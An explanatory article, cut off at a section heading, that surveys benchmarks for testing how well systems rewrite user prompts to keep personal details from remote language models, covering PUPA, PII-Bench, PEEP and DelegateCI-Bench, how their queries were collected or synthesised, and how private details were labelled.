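# Benchmarks of privacy-sensitive user queries: testing how well language-model systems protect personal information in prompts

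## What these benchmarks test and what one test item contains

Benchmarks of privacy-sensitive user queries test software that sits between a person and a large language model run by an outside company, such as the model behind ChatGPT. People put names, diagnoses, salaries and details of other people's lives into their requests. The software is meant to get a good answer from the model while sending it as little of this information as possible. Each test item pairs a request with a list of the private details in it, so that researchers can count how many reached the model and check how much worse the answer was.

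Li, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *PAPILLON*, named this task privacy-conscious delegation and published a dataset for it, PUPA (short for Private User Prompt Annotations). An invented request shows the difficulty:

> Write a letter to my manager, Dana Ruiz at Halden Freight in Tulsa, asking for four weeks' leave from 3 March. I am having surgery for endometriosis, and my sister Eva is paying my rent meanwhile.

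Requests like this are common. Ramírez, Birch and Titov (2025) found in *Controlling What You Share* that writing letters, emails and other messages accounted for 53 per cent of the tasks in PEEP, their larger collection of real queries.

### From the query to the final answer

Delegation uses a weaker local model and a more capable remote one. The local model runs on hardware the user trusts and may process all of the user's information. The company that runs the remote model should learn no more than it has to.

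The local model first turns the query into a rewritten prompt: "Write a polite letter to a manager asking for four weeks' leave from 3 March for gynaecological surgery." Only this text goes to the remote model, which returns a letter with gaps or general phrases where the names belong. The local model still has the original query, so it can put Dana Ruiz and Halden Freight back in and give the user a finished letter. Ramírez and colleagues add a check before the prompt is sent. A verifier (the local model under different instructions) compares the rewritten prompt with the user's wishes, and if the prompt fails, the local model answers the query without the remote model.

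The trusted side can include more than a user's laptop. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (Ganesh, More and colleagues, 2026) counts a bank's or employer's servers as part of the trusted environment when that organization stands between its staff and an outside model.

Researchers look for leaks in the rewritten prompt, which is the only text that reaches the untrusted side. They judge quality on the final answer, which can contain every private detail in the query without harm because it goes back to the person who supplied them.

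A test item therefore needs the query and a list of its private details. For the leave request, the list might include the manager's name, the employer, the city, the dates, the diagnosis, the sister's name, and the fact that she is paying the rent. Most datasets also distinguish the details a system should withhold from those it may send. To score quality, a researcher also needs a reference answer, which in PUPA is the reply that ChatGPT or GPT-4 originally gave the real user.

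### Why the remote side counts as untrusted

There is reason to distrust model providers even if they are not malicious. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as they stood in May 2025. All six companies appeared to train their models on users' chats by default, and some kept chats indefinitely. Most let users opt out, but users must first know about the practice, and a survey of 267 US users by Gumusel, Yan and Otenen found low awareness of privacy policies. King and colleagues studied consumer chatbots, whereas a delegation system would more likely reach the model through a paid API, where the terms on training and storage can differ.

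Stored text can also leak. In October 2026, *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (Tech Times UK, 2026) described a finding by the news outlet Cybernews that the AI service 302.ai had left 17.6 million files exposed, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information. Nobody has confirmed that an intruder took them. A month later Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models for other firms, disclosed its second security incident. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the incident exposed some chats with the assistant in Notion, a note-taking product. The Fireworks case is more instructive for delegation because the people affected had typed their text into another company's product, which shows that a user who trusts the company named on the screen may also be relying on its suppliers.

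Rewriting protects against all of these risks because a provider cannot train on, sell or lose a detail it never received. It does not hide the account, payment card or network address behind a request, which may still identify the user to the provider. For a user with a named account, keeping the diagnosis out of the prompt probably matters more than keeping out a name.

### Three simple policies

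The simplest policy is to send the query unchanged. The remote model then has all the information it could use, but the provider also receives everything in the query, including facts about Eva and Dana Ruiz, who had no say in sharing them. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2025) write in *PII-Bench* that the vast majority of users send their queries unchanged.

The obvious alternative is to remove every private detail, which requires deciding what counts as private. The usual starting point is personally identifiable information (PII), which is information that can reveal who someone is, such as a name, phone number or address. Redaction software looks for PII by type, so it would easily find "Dana Ruiz" or "Tulsa". It would probably miss the arrangement about the rent, which belongs to no standard type.

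A prompt can also reveal someone's identity without naming them. The writer of the leave request never gives a name, but a colleague could work out who it is from the employer, the manager and the first day of leave. Such facts are called quasi-identifiers because they identify a person only in combination. *Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues) gives the example of a city, an employer and a rare disease, which together can point to one individual.

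If the software also removes dates and health terms, the remote model must write a leave request with no starting date or reason. A local model can easily restore a name after "Dear", but it has more trouble restoring a paragraph that the remote model lacked the information to write. Shen and colleagues describe a recruiter who asks whether a candidate suits a senior research post. The model can't answer if the candidate's education and work history are masked, but it doesn't need the contact details. Deleting needed details, such as the education and work history in this example, is over-removal. It makes answers worse in practice. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini redacted queries in 2024, the share of its answers rated at least as good as the reference fell from 88.2 to 77.2 per cent.

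The third policy is to let the local model answer alone. No data leaves the user's machine, so leakage is zero, and for a short letter the result may be good. On harder tasks, a model that fits on the user's machine does worse than the best remote models. The gap changes with every new release on either side, so researchers usually run the local model alone as a baseline. A delegation system that can't beat this baseline has sent data out without improving the answers.

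A benchmark has to score both privacy and answer quality, because a system can do well on one by ignoring the other. An empty prompt leaks nothing, and an unedited prompt gives the remote model its best chance of answering well. Huang, Cao and Yang (2026) had to penalize empty output when training the rewriter in *Need to Know*, to stop it from scoring well on privacy by writing nothing.

A judge model, which is a language model used in place of a human marker, does much of the scoring. For PUPA, it checks whether the rewritten prompt contains each personal detail, then compares the final answer with the reference. Its verdicts may not match people's. In *User Perceptions vs. Proxy LLM Judges*, Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) had 94 people and five models rate the same responses to 90 privacy-sensitive scenarios. The correlation between the models' average ratings and the people's ranged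 from 0.24 to 0.68, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. The people also agreed poorly with one another. These ratings were matters of opinion, such as whether a response respected privacy norms, and it is easier for a judge model to check whether a prompt contains "Halden Freight".

### Which details belong in the prompt

If sending everything and sending nothing are both poor choices, a system needs a principle for choosing which details to send. Several of these benchmarks draw on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy holds when information flows according to the norms of its context. Five parameters describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the terms on which the information is shared). For example, a patient who tells a surgeon about endometriosis in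 confidence is following the norms of medicine, but the surgeon would break those norms by telling the patient's landlord.

Huang and colleagues apply the scheme to delegation. The user is the sender, the remote model is the recipient, and the subject may be the user or somebody else, such as Eva. Their transmission principle is task necessity, meaning that a detail should go to the remote model only if the model needs it to help with the task. In their example, the model needs to know about a peanut allergy to suggest hiking snacks, but not to write a script that renames files. Redaction by type handles the allergy the same way in both requests, so it gets one of them wrong.

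By this rule, the prompt sent to the provider should include the dates of the leave but not mention Eva or the rent. The diagnosis is harder to judge because "gynaecological surgery" reveals less than "endometriosis" and more than "surgery", and a reasonable person could defend any of the three. Task necessity is also a narrow reading of Nissenbaum's theory, since it doesn't account for consent. Some users would accept a vaguer letter to keep the operation private. Ramírez and colleagues let the user decide by writing a privacy profile, a plain-language statement of what may and may not be shared.

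### How often people disclose private details

Estimates of how often users disclose private information vary enormously, mostly because researchers count different things. *Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar and colleagues, 2026) used 102,627 conversations, collected in August 2025, that users of ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had shared by public link. The researchers were able to analyse 100,342 of them and found a private disclosure in 8,131, or 8.1 per cent. Location was the most common category, and health made up under 4 per cent of the cases. The published counts work out at about 7 per cent for ChatGPT, 10 per cent for Gemini and 37 per cent for Copilot. Most of the sample came from ChatGPT, so the overall figure largely reflects disclosures on that platform.

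Mollaeefar and colleagues call their result a lower bound, arguing that people share the chats they consider fit for others to see. That selection effect is plausible, but the count came from a language model that reached 77.5 per cent accuracy against expert annotators, and errors of that size could make the count too high or too low.

An earlier study, *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024), reported a far higher figure for a sample of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT and GPT-4, gathered with users' consent. A commercial detector flagged some form of PII in over 70 per cent of queries, and almost 15 per cent involved a sensitive topic outside PII, such as drug use or sexual preferences. The detector also flagged company names and the names of characters in stories, so 70 per cent overstates how many people disclosed something personal.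 WildChat offered free access in exchange for the data, which may have attracted people with requests they preferred not to make elsewhere. When Ramírez and colleagues filtered the same collection for PEEP, they kept 15,282 of 837,989 conversations, less than 2 per cent, as private communication.

The most relevant figure for delegation is the share of queries that contain information that is both sensitive and unnecessary. Huang and colleagues cite a 2025 count by Ngong and colleagues, who, after some initial filtering, found such information in 2,849 of 11,305 conversations (about a quarter) from ShareGPT, a collection of chats that users chose to post. None of these rates affects a benchmark score, because the datasets consist of queries that contain private details, but they help estimate how often a protective system would have something to remove or hide.

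### Related tests and the four main datasets

Two well-known privacy benchmarks, ConfAIde and PrivacyLens, test whether a model's output reveals a secret to the wrong person when the model already has that secret, perhaps from a meeting transcript or an email thread. Wu and colleagues describe ConfAIde runs in which models put sensitive details into a meeting summary. In delegation, the leak happens earlier, when the remote model receives the text, so it would occur even if that model's output never revealed anything. Tests of memorisation try to make a model reproduce personal information from its training data. Ganesh and colleagues exclude them from the study of prompt privacy for that reason, although a model can also memorise personal information from prompts if its provider trains on chats.

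The datasets for delegation itself differ most on what a system should protect. Li and colleagues count all the PII they extracted from a query as information to protect. In PII-Bench, Shen and colleagues protect only the PII that is irrelevant to the question, and in DelegateCI-Bench, Huang and colleagues extend that idea to sensitive facts of any kind. In PEEP, by Ramírez and colleagues, the privacy profile determines what to protect. PII-Bench and PEEP both date from 2025 and appeared at ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference, in July 2026.

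| Dataset | Year | Size | Source of queries | What counts as protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUPA | 2024 | 901 | Real, from WildChat | All PII marked in the query |
| PII-Bench | 2025 | 2,842 | Synthetic | PII that the question does not require |
| PEEP | 2025 | 15,282 | Real, from WildChat, in 64 languages | Whatever the privacy profile forbids (the profiles are synthetic) |
| DelegateCI-Bench | 2026 | 3,167 | Mostly synthetic, with 345 from WildChat and 950 adapted from medical exam questions | Sensitive details that the task does not need |

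## Collecting real queries or writing synthetic ones

A benchmark needs hundreds or thousands of requests containing private details, but people who send such requests usually don't want strangers to read them. Li and colleagues and Ramírez and colleagues searched WildChat for real requests, while Shen and colleagues and Huang and colleagues had language models write most of theirs. Real queries show what people disclose, but they cover only the people and topics in the log. A synthetic query can contain any detail the researchers choose and can be released without exposing anyone, but it may not resemble anything a user would type.

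### Filtering real conversations

PUPA began with existing labels from *Trust No Bot*, for which Mireshghallah and colleagues had used GPT-4 to sort 5,000 WildChat conversations into 11 contexts. Li and colleagues kept three of these: applications for jobs, visas and similar things; financial and corporate information; and quoted emails and messages. People tend to give names and companies word for word in these contexts, which makes the private details easier to extract. This choice favours queries like the leave request, which names a manager and an employer, over a question about endometriosis with no names in it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that medical conditions and sexual preferences are also private but harder to extract.

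The three topics made up only a small part of the 5,000 conversations, so Li and colleagues extended the labelling to the rest of WildChat, about a million conversations. They first tested three OpenAI models against the existing labels using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of flagged conversations that belong to a topic) with recall (the share of a topic's conversations that the model flags). Over all categories, GPT-4-turbo scored 0.91, GPT-4o-mini 0.84 and GPT-3.5-turbo 0.69. They chose GPT-4o-mini because they could afford to run it on the whole collection.

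The overall score makes that choice look better than it was. On the topics that PUPA uses, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.72 for financial and corporate information, 0.63 for applications and 0.48 for quoted emails, so other kinds of conversation must account for much of the overall 0.84. It missed about six in ten quoted emails (a recall of 0.39). A benchmark can tolerate missed examples if the classifier finds enough others, but the ones a weak classifier finds are probably the most obvious. The reference labels also came from GPT-4, so these scores measure agreement between models. Even GPT-4-turbo, which had produced the labels, did not fully reproduce them.

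Li and colleagues then split each conversation into turns, each consisting of one user message and its reply. They used a language model to identify messages that could not be answered without the rest of the conversation, and dropped them. They then extracted the PII from the remaining messages and dropped those that contained none. This left 901 queries, 237 from the original labels and 664 from the new ones.

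They reserved the 664 for tuning their system's prompts and used the 237 to compare systems. The mix of topics differs between the two sets, with applications making up 41 per cent of the tuning queries but only 16 per cent of the comparison queries, nearly half of which concern financial and corporate matters. With only 237 comparison queries, a score of 85 per cent has a margin of about 4.5 points either way from sampling error alone, so a gap of two or three points between systems means little.

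Ramírez and colleagues searched the same log for PEEP without limiting the search to particular topics. They first used a small, 8-billion-parameter Llama model to remove 442,591 technical questions about software. These seldom contain personal data, although they can expose a company's code. They then filtered the remaining 395,398 queries with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which was too expensive to run on everything, and kept 15,282, or about 4 per cent.

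The wording of the second filter probably shaped the dataset. The prompt was used to check whether a query might contain "private communication, such as a CV, an email or a text message", which helps explain why writing messages makes up over half of PEEP's tasks. Questions about what a symptom might be do not fit that description well, and medical advice and diagnosis make up 1.1 per cent of the tasks. These shares may reflect the filter as much as what people asked.

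PEEP's queries are much more varied in language. English accounts for only 55 per cent of them, followed by French at 12 and Chinese at 9. The queries date from 2023 and 2024, and Ramírez and colleagues found that between those two years the combined share of English and Chinese fell from 64 to 47 per cent, while the share of medical advice nearly doubled. Because the mix changed this much in a year, it may not reflect what people type in late 2026.

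Both datasets also depend on who used WildChat. The request for consent may have deterred people with something to hide, countering the appeal of free access to those with sensitive requests. It is hard to say which effect was larger. Either way, the log is unlikely to contain many employees using a company's internal assistant or patients using a hospital's, though a delegation system might well serve both groups.

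### How scarce suitable queries are

To test whether a system can tell needed private details from unneeded ones, researchers want queries that contain both. Huang and colleagues argue that real logs hold too few of these queries, based on the ShareGPT count by Ngong, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) in *Protecting Users From Themselves*.

The count is a weaker argument than it looks. Ngong and colleagues began with over 90,000 ShareGPT conversations and kept the 11,305 that had a single turn and between 25 and 2,500 words. A large Llama model then judged whether each one disclosed sensitive information that the task did not require, and it flagged about 8,000. To limit computing costs, the researchers kept only the 2,849 in which the model could name the main context and sort the details into essential and non-essential. The familiar figure of 25 per cent is the share left after this last selection,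 while the model had flagged possible oversharing in roughly 70 per cent of the 11,305 conversations.

Huang and colleagues found a much lower rate when they searched WildChat themselves. They extracted about 50,000 single-turn English queries from 352,000 conversations. GPT-4o-mini selected 656 of these, or 1.3 per cent, as exposing private information irrelevant to the task. GPT-4o labelled the details in each, and 345 queries were included in the benchmark. Any differences between ShareGPT and WildChat users are probably too small to explain a gap between 1 per cent and 25 or 70 per cent. More likely, the different models and instructions resulted in stricter or looser criteria, in which case nobody has a good estimate of how rare these queries are.

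A better argument for synthetic queries is that benchmark designers can control what they contain. A benchmark of task necessity should include the same detail in a task that needs it and in one that does not, as in the earlier peanut allergy example. Users have no reason to supply such pairs. Huang and colleagues vary their queries along five axes, which allow 132,000 combinations if each query takes one value from each axis. A log of a few thousand usable queries could cover only a fraction of them.

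### Writing the query after the labels

Huang and colleagues built most of DelegateCI-Bench by what they call reverse synthesis, deciding which details a query would contain, and which of them the task would need, before generating the query. A program draws values from the five axes below, and a language model then writes a message to fit them. The right-hand column shows the values that would suit the leave request.

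| Axis | Number of values | Values that fit the leave request |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | 11 | Employment and applications |
| Task type | 20 | Writing a communication |
| Sensitive attribute | 30 | Name, dates, physical health, financial situation |
| Subject (whom the detail is about) | 5 | Self, family, coworker |
| Disclosure style | 4 | Direct, in short factual statements |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the queries. Its instructions listed the needed and unneeded details and asked for a realistic message of 30 to 150 words that included all of them. GPT-4o then read each message without seeing the original lists and sorted its details into needed and unneeded. Huang and colleagues accepted a query with details on both original lists only if GPT-4o put at least 80 per cent of the details from each in the correct list. They matched details by shared words or similar meaning to allow for paraphrase.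 About 85 per cent of the queries passed, and only these went into the benchmark. Fewer than 5 per cent failed badly.

Huang and colleagues describe the resulting labels as correct by construction. The second model helps filter out queries in which the writer dropped a detail or made its purpose unclear. But it also removes queries for which GPT-4o's output differed from the plan on what the task needed, and some of those differences must have been reasonable. A query like the leave request, where people could argue over how much of the diagnosis the remote model needs, is more likely to fail this check than one with an obvious answer, so the benchmark is probably easier than real use in this respect. Huang and colleagues refer to results on human agreement with the labels, but the appendix they cite contains none.

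Another difficulty is that the instructions to the writer describe the unneeded details as oversharing that "must be safely removable", so a model that follows them closely may put those details where they are easy to cut. In one published example, a user asks how to tell a partner about a father's schizophrenia and adds, in a separate sentence, that they are between jobs and using up their savings. A system can delete that sentence without understanding much about the request. The sentence about Eva's rent in the leave request is just as easy to remove, but the surgery is both private and the reason for the letter.

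Huang and colleagues took some steps against this. Two of the four disclosure styles require details to be implied or scattered over several sentences. In 15 per cent of draws, the program also sets a trap. Most traps give two people the same type of detail, so that the task needs, say, the user's medication but not a friend's. In the others, the task depends on a detail that looks removable, such as a name. These queries should be harder, but they are a small share of the total.

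Shen and colleagues built PII-Bench in a different order, starting with personal details, then generating a description of a person, and then a question. They generated 55 kinds of details, using fixed rules for things like phone numbers and a language model for things like employers and addresses. For a description of one person, they drew between 4 and 16 details at random. They then used GPT-4o to find contradictions and change the details that caused them. For example, a 22-year-old with 15 years' experience as a senior engineer became a junior engineer with two years' experience. They also used GPT-4o to write up the corrected details as a CV, an employee record or a self-introduction. For descriptions of several people, they also specified a relationship, such as colleagues or parent and child, and made the details agree with it.

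To write each question, the researchers picked one to three of the details and had the model invent a situation that required them. Five professional annotators and the researchers then checked the labels and questions, more human checking than Li and colleagues or Huang and colleagues describe for their labels. The result is 1,214 items about one person and 1,228 about several. Another 200 items represent the longest and densest cases, and a final 200 each combine five descriptions into something like a forum thread, with 51 details on average.

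With random selection, most details in a description are not needed to answer the question. Descriptions contain 7.7 details on average in the single-person items and 13 in those about several people, but the question needs only about two in either case. Someone who asks for help with a letter mostly includes facts that seem relevant, so real queries probably have a larger share of needed details and more details that may or may not be needed.

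The kinds of personal detail in PII-Bench also differ from those in real queries. Numbers and codes, such as phone numbers, email addresses, bank accounts and passports, make up 16 per cent of the details in its single-person items, more than one per description. In PEEP, at most 8 per cent of queries contain a phone number, email address, identity document or payment card, while 68 per cent contain occupations and 51 per cent contain connections to other people. Being good at finding account numbers will therefore help a system more on PII-Bench than in real use.

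Shen and colleagues tested whether their synthetic items gave misleading results. They built 100 items from the public profiles of 20 prominent AI researchers, marking the PII by hand and having experts write the questions. Models ranked almost identically on these and on the synthetic single-person items, with rank correlations of 0.988 or higher, and their absolute scores were also close. This is good evidence that an invented biography is about as difficult as a real one.

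It is much weaker evidence about real prompts. The 100 items have the same form as the synthetic ones, a tidy biography followed by a question, and no user sent them to a chatbot. Well-known researchers' biographies are also likely to be in the models' training data. The models ranged from 7 billion parameters to the largest commercial systems of early 2025, and a range that wide would tend to produce a similar ranking on almost any reasonable test.

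### Adding private details to existing text

A compromise is to add private details to existing text. Huang and colleagues did this for the 950 medical items in DelegateCI-Bench. They took multiple-choice questions in the style of medical board exams from a public collection released with HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical language model. GPT-4o used each question's worked solution and verified answer to pick out the facts that decide the answer, copying them word for word. It then rewrote the question to include invented private details with no clinical relevance.

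The verified answers are an advantage. If a system deletes a decisive symptom, the final answer is likely to be wrong, and no judge model is needed to compare replies. But this is an unusual privacy test, because the clinical facts describe an imaginary patient and few people write to a chatbot about their own health in the form of an exam question.

The invented details seem easy to separate from the question. Huang and colleagues ran Presidio, a Microsoft tool that redacts information by type. It left at least one unneeded detail in 89.6 per cent of the general queries but in only 1.8 per cent of the medical ones, where it also kept 95 per cent of the needed facts. This is probably because the invented details were mostly names, dates and other standard types, while the facts needed for a diagnosis were not. A low leak rate on the medical queries is therefore poor evidence that a system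 can identify what a task requires.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, tried to make added personal details fit better. They drew 61,275 candidate prompts from WildChat and two other public collections of chatbot conversations, ShareGPT-X and LMSYS-Chat-1M, balancing them by source, language, length and subject. Some prompts already contained private details. For each of the rest, they chose the invented personal profile closest in meaning to the prompt. DeepSeek-V4-Flash rated from 1 to 5 how well personal details would fit the prompt, and the researchers worked the profile into prompts that scored at least 3.

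The final dataset has 5,928 real queries and 3,829 with added details. The tasks in the second group also come from real users, and the match between profile and prompt should make the added details less conspicuous than a random fact about somebody's salary. This is untested, since a model rated the suitability. The researchers checked 200 queries by hand, found an error rate of 2.5 per cent, and kept those 200 as their test set, which is even smaller than PUPA's.

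The evidence favours real queries for estimating how well a system will do with ordinary users, and synthetic ones for finding out which kinds of detail it mishandles. It would help to see the same systems scored separately on both. DelegateCI-Bench contains both kinds, including 345 WildChat queries that Huang and colleagues added as a check on realism. But its main results pool the WildChat queries with the synthetic ones under a single "general" heading, so readers can't tell whether the systems would rank the same way on each.

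### One message at a time

All four datasets treat a query as a single message. Li and colleagues dropped messages that depended on earlier ones. Ramírez and colleagues kept only the first message of each conversation, because it usually states the user's main goal, and joined it to the second when the first was just a greeting. Ngong and colleagues limited turns and length, which together removed about seven in eight ShareGPT conversations.

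Benchmarks use single messages for a practical reason: they are far easier to score. In a longer conversation, researchers would have to track what the remote model had already received to decide whether a new prompt leaked anything. But single-message benchmarks miss disclosures that build up. Someone might name Halden Freight in one message and mention surgery three messages later, and neither message would look very revealing alone. Ngong and colleagues note that a conversation can also shift from one purpose to another, such as from mental health to money, which changes the details the task requires.

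### Consent, names and later use

Li and colleagues justify using WildChat by pointing out that its users gave consent before they began chatting. That consent doesn't cover other people mentioned in the messages, such as Eva or Dana Ruiz. In PEEP, 43 per cent of queries involve two people, 10 per cent involve three, and 2.5 per cent involve four or more, so more than half of the dataset reveals something about a person who probably never heard of WildChat. For people other than the user, Ramírez and colleagues extracted 4.1 types of information on average.

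Automatic redaction had only partly protected these people. About 6 per cent of PEEP's queries contained placeholders where Presidio had removed a name, number or address. Ramírez and colleagues found that a name hidden behind a placeholder often appeared in full elsewhere in the same query. They substituted new names from a list of 1,000 and scrambled the letters and digits in phone numbers, card numbers, identity documents and web links. Li and colleagues said they would replace full names in PUPA with random ones and remove inappropriate content before release.

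Ramírez and colleagues also read the data in several rounds and removed 425 queries they considered too risky to distribute. These included private contracts, detailed accounts of people's criminal histories, and an employee's request for a pay rise that gave their name, employer and current salary. All of them were already in a public dataset, and the researchers reported them to WildChat's creators. Given how many they found, anyone who builds a benchmark from public chat logs will probably need to read some of the data by hand.

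Replacing names protects people only partly. The steps that Ramírez and colleagues list do not cover quasi-identifiers such as employers, towns and job titles. When they printed one query in their paper, they also changed the place names to prevent re-identification. The original conversations remain public in WildChat, so anyone who wanted a real name could search there for an unaltered sentence from the benchmark.

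Replacing names can also make the test's labels wrong. Ramírez and colleagues extracted the private details before anonymising them, and a gender or nationality label often depends on a name. If a manager called "Dana Ruiz" becomes "Piotr Nowak", the text may no longer support a label that says the manager is a woman, and a system could get credit for hiding information that wasn't there.

Running a benchmark on real queries discloses them again, since the remote model and often the judge model belong to outside companies. Li and colleagues therefore wanted queries that commercial models had already received. WildChat's users were talking to OpenAI's models, so sending the same text back to OpenAI reveals little. Testing another company's model gives the text to a new recipient, although that company could already have downloaded WildChat.

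Developers may have trained newer models on WildChat, including the replies that serve as PUPA's reference answers. A remote model trained on a conversation might supply details that the rewritten prompt leaves out, making the delegation system look better than it is. The risk is probably greater for the medical items in DelegateCI-Bench, because HuatuoGPT-o1's developers published the source questions and solutions specifically as training material. A model that has memorized an answer can give it even after the rewriter has deleted the decisive symptom, which would hide the over-removal that these items are meant to detect.

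Synthetic queries are new when researchers write them, but like real queries they become public on release. Shen and colleagues or Huang and colleagues could then rerun their procedures and produce a fresh set within days. Replacing PUPA or PEEP would require a new log of real conversations, new consent and another round of checking by hand.

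## Marking the private details in each query

Researchers need a list of the private details in each query to use as an answer key. A system loses nothing for sending the remote model a private detail that the list omits, but it is penalized for leaving in a harmless phrase that the list includes. Huang et al. and Shen et al. knew most of their details in advance because they had invented them. Li et al. and Ramírez et al. had to extract theirs from messages that real people had typed. Both of these teams used a language model to do this, but gave it very different instructions.

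### Redacting the query to find its details

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini copy each query, replacing any PII it found with a placeholder and leaving every other word unchanged. A program then recovered the missing text by matching the words on either side of each placeholder to the original query. In the leave request, the first placeholder would appear between "my manager," and "at". The program would find those words in the original and extract the text between them, "Dana Ruiz".

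The match failed if the model had altered the surrounding text, perhaps by correcting a typo, or if the two versions encoded special characters differently. In those cases, the researchers showed the model both versions and asked what each placeholder had replaced. Finally, they merged duplicates, so that a name used four times counted once. This left about three details per query.

They redacted first for several reasons. The queries average about 1,400 characters and some include a whole CV, so a model asked to list the private details might skip some. They also needed redacted copies to test how redaction affects answers. And they could reuse a prompt from Singhal, Zambrano and colleagues (2024), who had found that GPT-4 caught 95 per cent of the PII in posts from online education forums. That figure may not carry over to PUPA, which used a smaller model on different kinds of text.

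GPT-4 had also removed much that was not PII, and PUPA's published examples suggest a similar problem. In one, a student wants an email to the "russian ministry of education", and the list of private details includes the ministry, even though it is a public body and the intended recipient. In another, the user spells what is apparently one colleague's name as both "Elenora" and "Eleanora", and each spelling is marked as a separate detail. Li and colleagues also told their judge model to ignore celebrities' names when looking for leaks, presumably because the redaction step had marked some as private.

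Because each query has so few details, these errors can change its leak rate substantially. If a query's list contains three real details and one harmless phrase, a rewrite that hides the three but keeps the phrase gets a leak rate of 25 per cent instead of zero. Excessive redaction also makes queries harder to answer, which probably explains part of the drop in quality that Li and colleagues measured.

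In 2024 they left manual verification of the redactions and extracted details for future work, and no checked version appears to have followed. Their human study of leak judgments doesn't provide that check, because participants were given the list of details already extracted. The dataset has only about 2,600 marks, few enough for a small team to check by hand.

Larger datasets need some automation. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) describes a check of 1,000 tutoring transcripts that the data provider had already redacted. A language model classified each redaction as PII, not PII or uncertain, and looked for PII that the provider had missed. Researchers voted on its output and revised the prompt until it resolved at least 95 per cent of the problems they had marked, then ran the revised prompt on all the transcripts. The 95 per cent covers only known mistakes,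 so it is not an accuracy rate.

Some human checking is still necessary because the labelling model and the system under test can miss the same details. If both miss a nickname, the system can still get a perfect score for that query. *ReCoPII* (2026), a paper on building datasets for masking PII, notes that generated labels can agree with a model for reasons unrelated to correctness. It therefore also tests its systems on 100 pairs of documents with labels that annotators have verified.

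### What counts as a private detail

The redaction prompt for PUPA lists people's names, company names, places of origin, current locations, addresses and social media links for removal. It doesn't mention health or dates, so GPT-4o-mini would probably have left "endometriosis" in the leave request, and the diagnosis would not have been on the list of private details. A rewritten prompt could then include the diagnosis and still get a perfect privacy score, as long as it left out the names and places.

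Shen and colleagues use a broader scheme for PII-Bench, with seven types: names, codes, locations, organisations, demographic information, dates and times, and quantities. These divide into 55 subtypes, of which 17 are demographic, including blood type, political affiliation and medical condition. Another 12 are codes, such as passport numbers, and 12 are quantities, all financial. Shen and colleagues dropped the "miscellaneous" type from an earlier scheme because its boundaries were unclear. This probably makes the labels more consistent, but it leaves no type for a fact such as who pays someone's rent.

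PEEP has only 21 attributes, but they cover more of a person's life. Ramírez and colleagues arrange them in four groups:

- **Hard PII:** name, passport or identity number, phone number, email address, credit card and web link.
- **Demographics:** age, nationality, marital status, gender and location.
- **Biography:** occupation, education, work and health.
- **Soft PII:** hobbies, habits, religion, languages, whether the person has children, and connections to other people.

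The soft attributes seldom identify anyone on their own, but together they can build up a profile. Applied to the leave request, the three schemes would probably give these labels:

| Detail | PUPA | PII-Bench | PEEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana Ruiz | Name | Name | Name |
| Halden Freight | Company | Organisation | Work |
| Tulsa | Place | Location | Location |
| Four weeks from 3 March | None | Date or time | None |
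| Endometriosis | None | Demographic | Health |
| Eva is the writer's sister | Name only | Name only | Name and connection |
| Eva is paying the rent | None | None | None |
| The writer is probably a woman | None | None | Gender |

The last row shows the biggest difference between PEEP and the other two. Ramírez and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model, a version of Llama trained on output from DeepSeek-R1, to fill in a profile of the user and everyone else in the query. They told it to guess when information was ambiguous. For example, it could assume a gender or infer a country from a currency or a regional food.

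One user mentions going to the Co-op to "buy some ham to make Roderick's tea". The label places the user in the United Kingdom, based on the supermarket, the British spelling elsewhere in the letter, and the use of "tea" for an evening meal. The inference is sound, and a remote model could also make it, so a benchmark that marked only explicit facts would miss this leak.

Other guesses have much weaker support. One user who wants help with flirtatious messages, apparently on Tinder, is labeled as single, though people in relationships also use dating apps. Another user, who describes giving several sums of money to someone they had started dating 14 days earlier, is labeled as having a habit of lending money to friends. That label gets both the payment and the relationship wrong.

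Ramírez and colleagues report no error rate for these labels, but they did check how often a label's wording appears in English queries. It appeared least often for marital status and gender, at 63 and 61 per cent, so more than a third of those labels must come from inference. The inferred share may be higher, because the published code accepts a match anywhere in the text. For example, the label "male" would match the word "female".

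Some correctly labeled details are almost impossible to protect. Nearly half of PEEP's queries have a language label, often because the user wrote in a language other than English. A system can't hide that someone knows Spanish if the task is to translate a Spanish text.

To find out which attributes people consider sensitive, Ramírez and colleagues surveyed 43 volunteers. Almost all were uncomfortable giving a chatbot their passport number (98 per cent), credit card number (98) or phone number (95). They disagreed about nearly everything else:

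| Information | Uncomfortable sharing it (%) |
|---|---|
| Health history | 63 |
| Location | 61 |
| Name | 58 |
| Work history | 54 |
| Habits | 49 |
| Religion | 40 |
| Hobbies | 23 |
| Languages | 16 |

Health was also the only item that people became notably more willing to share if withholding it might make the answers worse. The sample is too small to rank the top few items, since each figure has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. The sample is also unusual, because the researchers recruited through their university's internal channels and social media, and nearly half of the respondents were academics or doctoral students working on AI. The questions covered only the respondents' own information, so the survey doesn't show how people feel about disclosing facts about someone else, such as a sister or a manager.

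Even so, it gives little support to a scheme that always protects names and ignores health. In *Automated Annotation of Privacy Information in User Interactions with Large Language Models*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) also consider PII tagging insufficient, because many people use chatbots under their real identities. Their multilingual dataset has 249,000 queries and 154,000 marked phrases, so at least 95,000 queries have nothing marked. Researchers can use those queries to measure false alarms, which they can't do with PUPA because Li and colleagues dropped every query without PII.

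### How finely to divide the details

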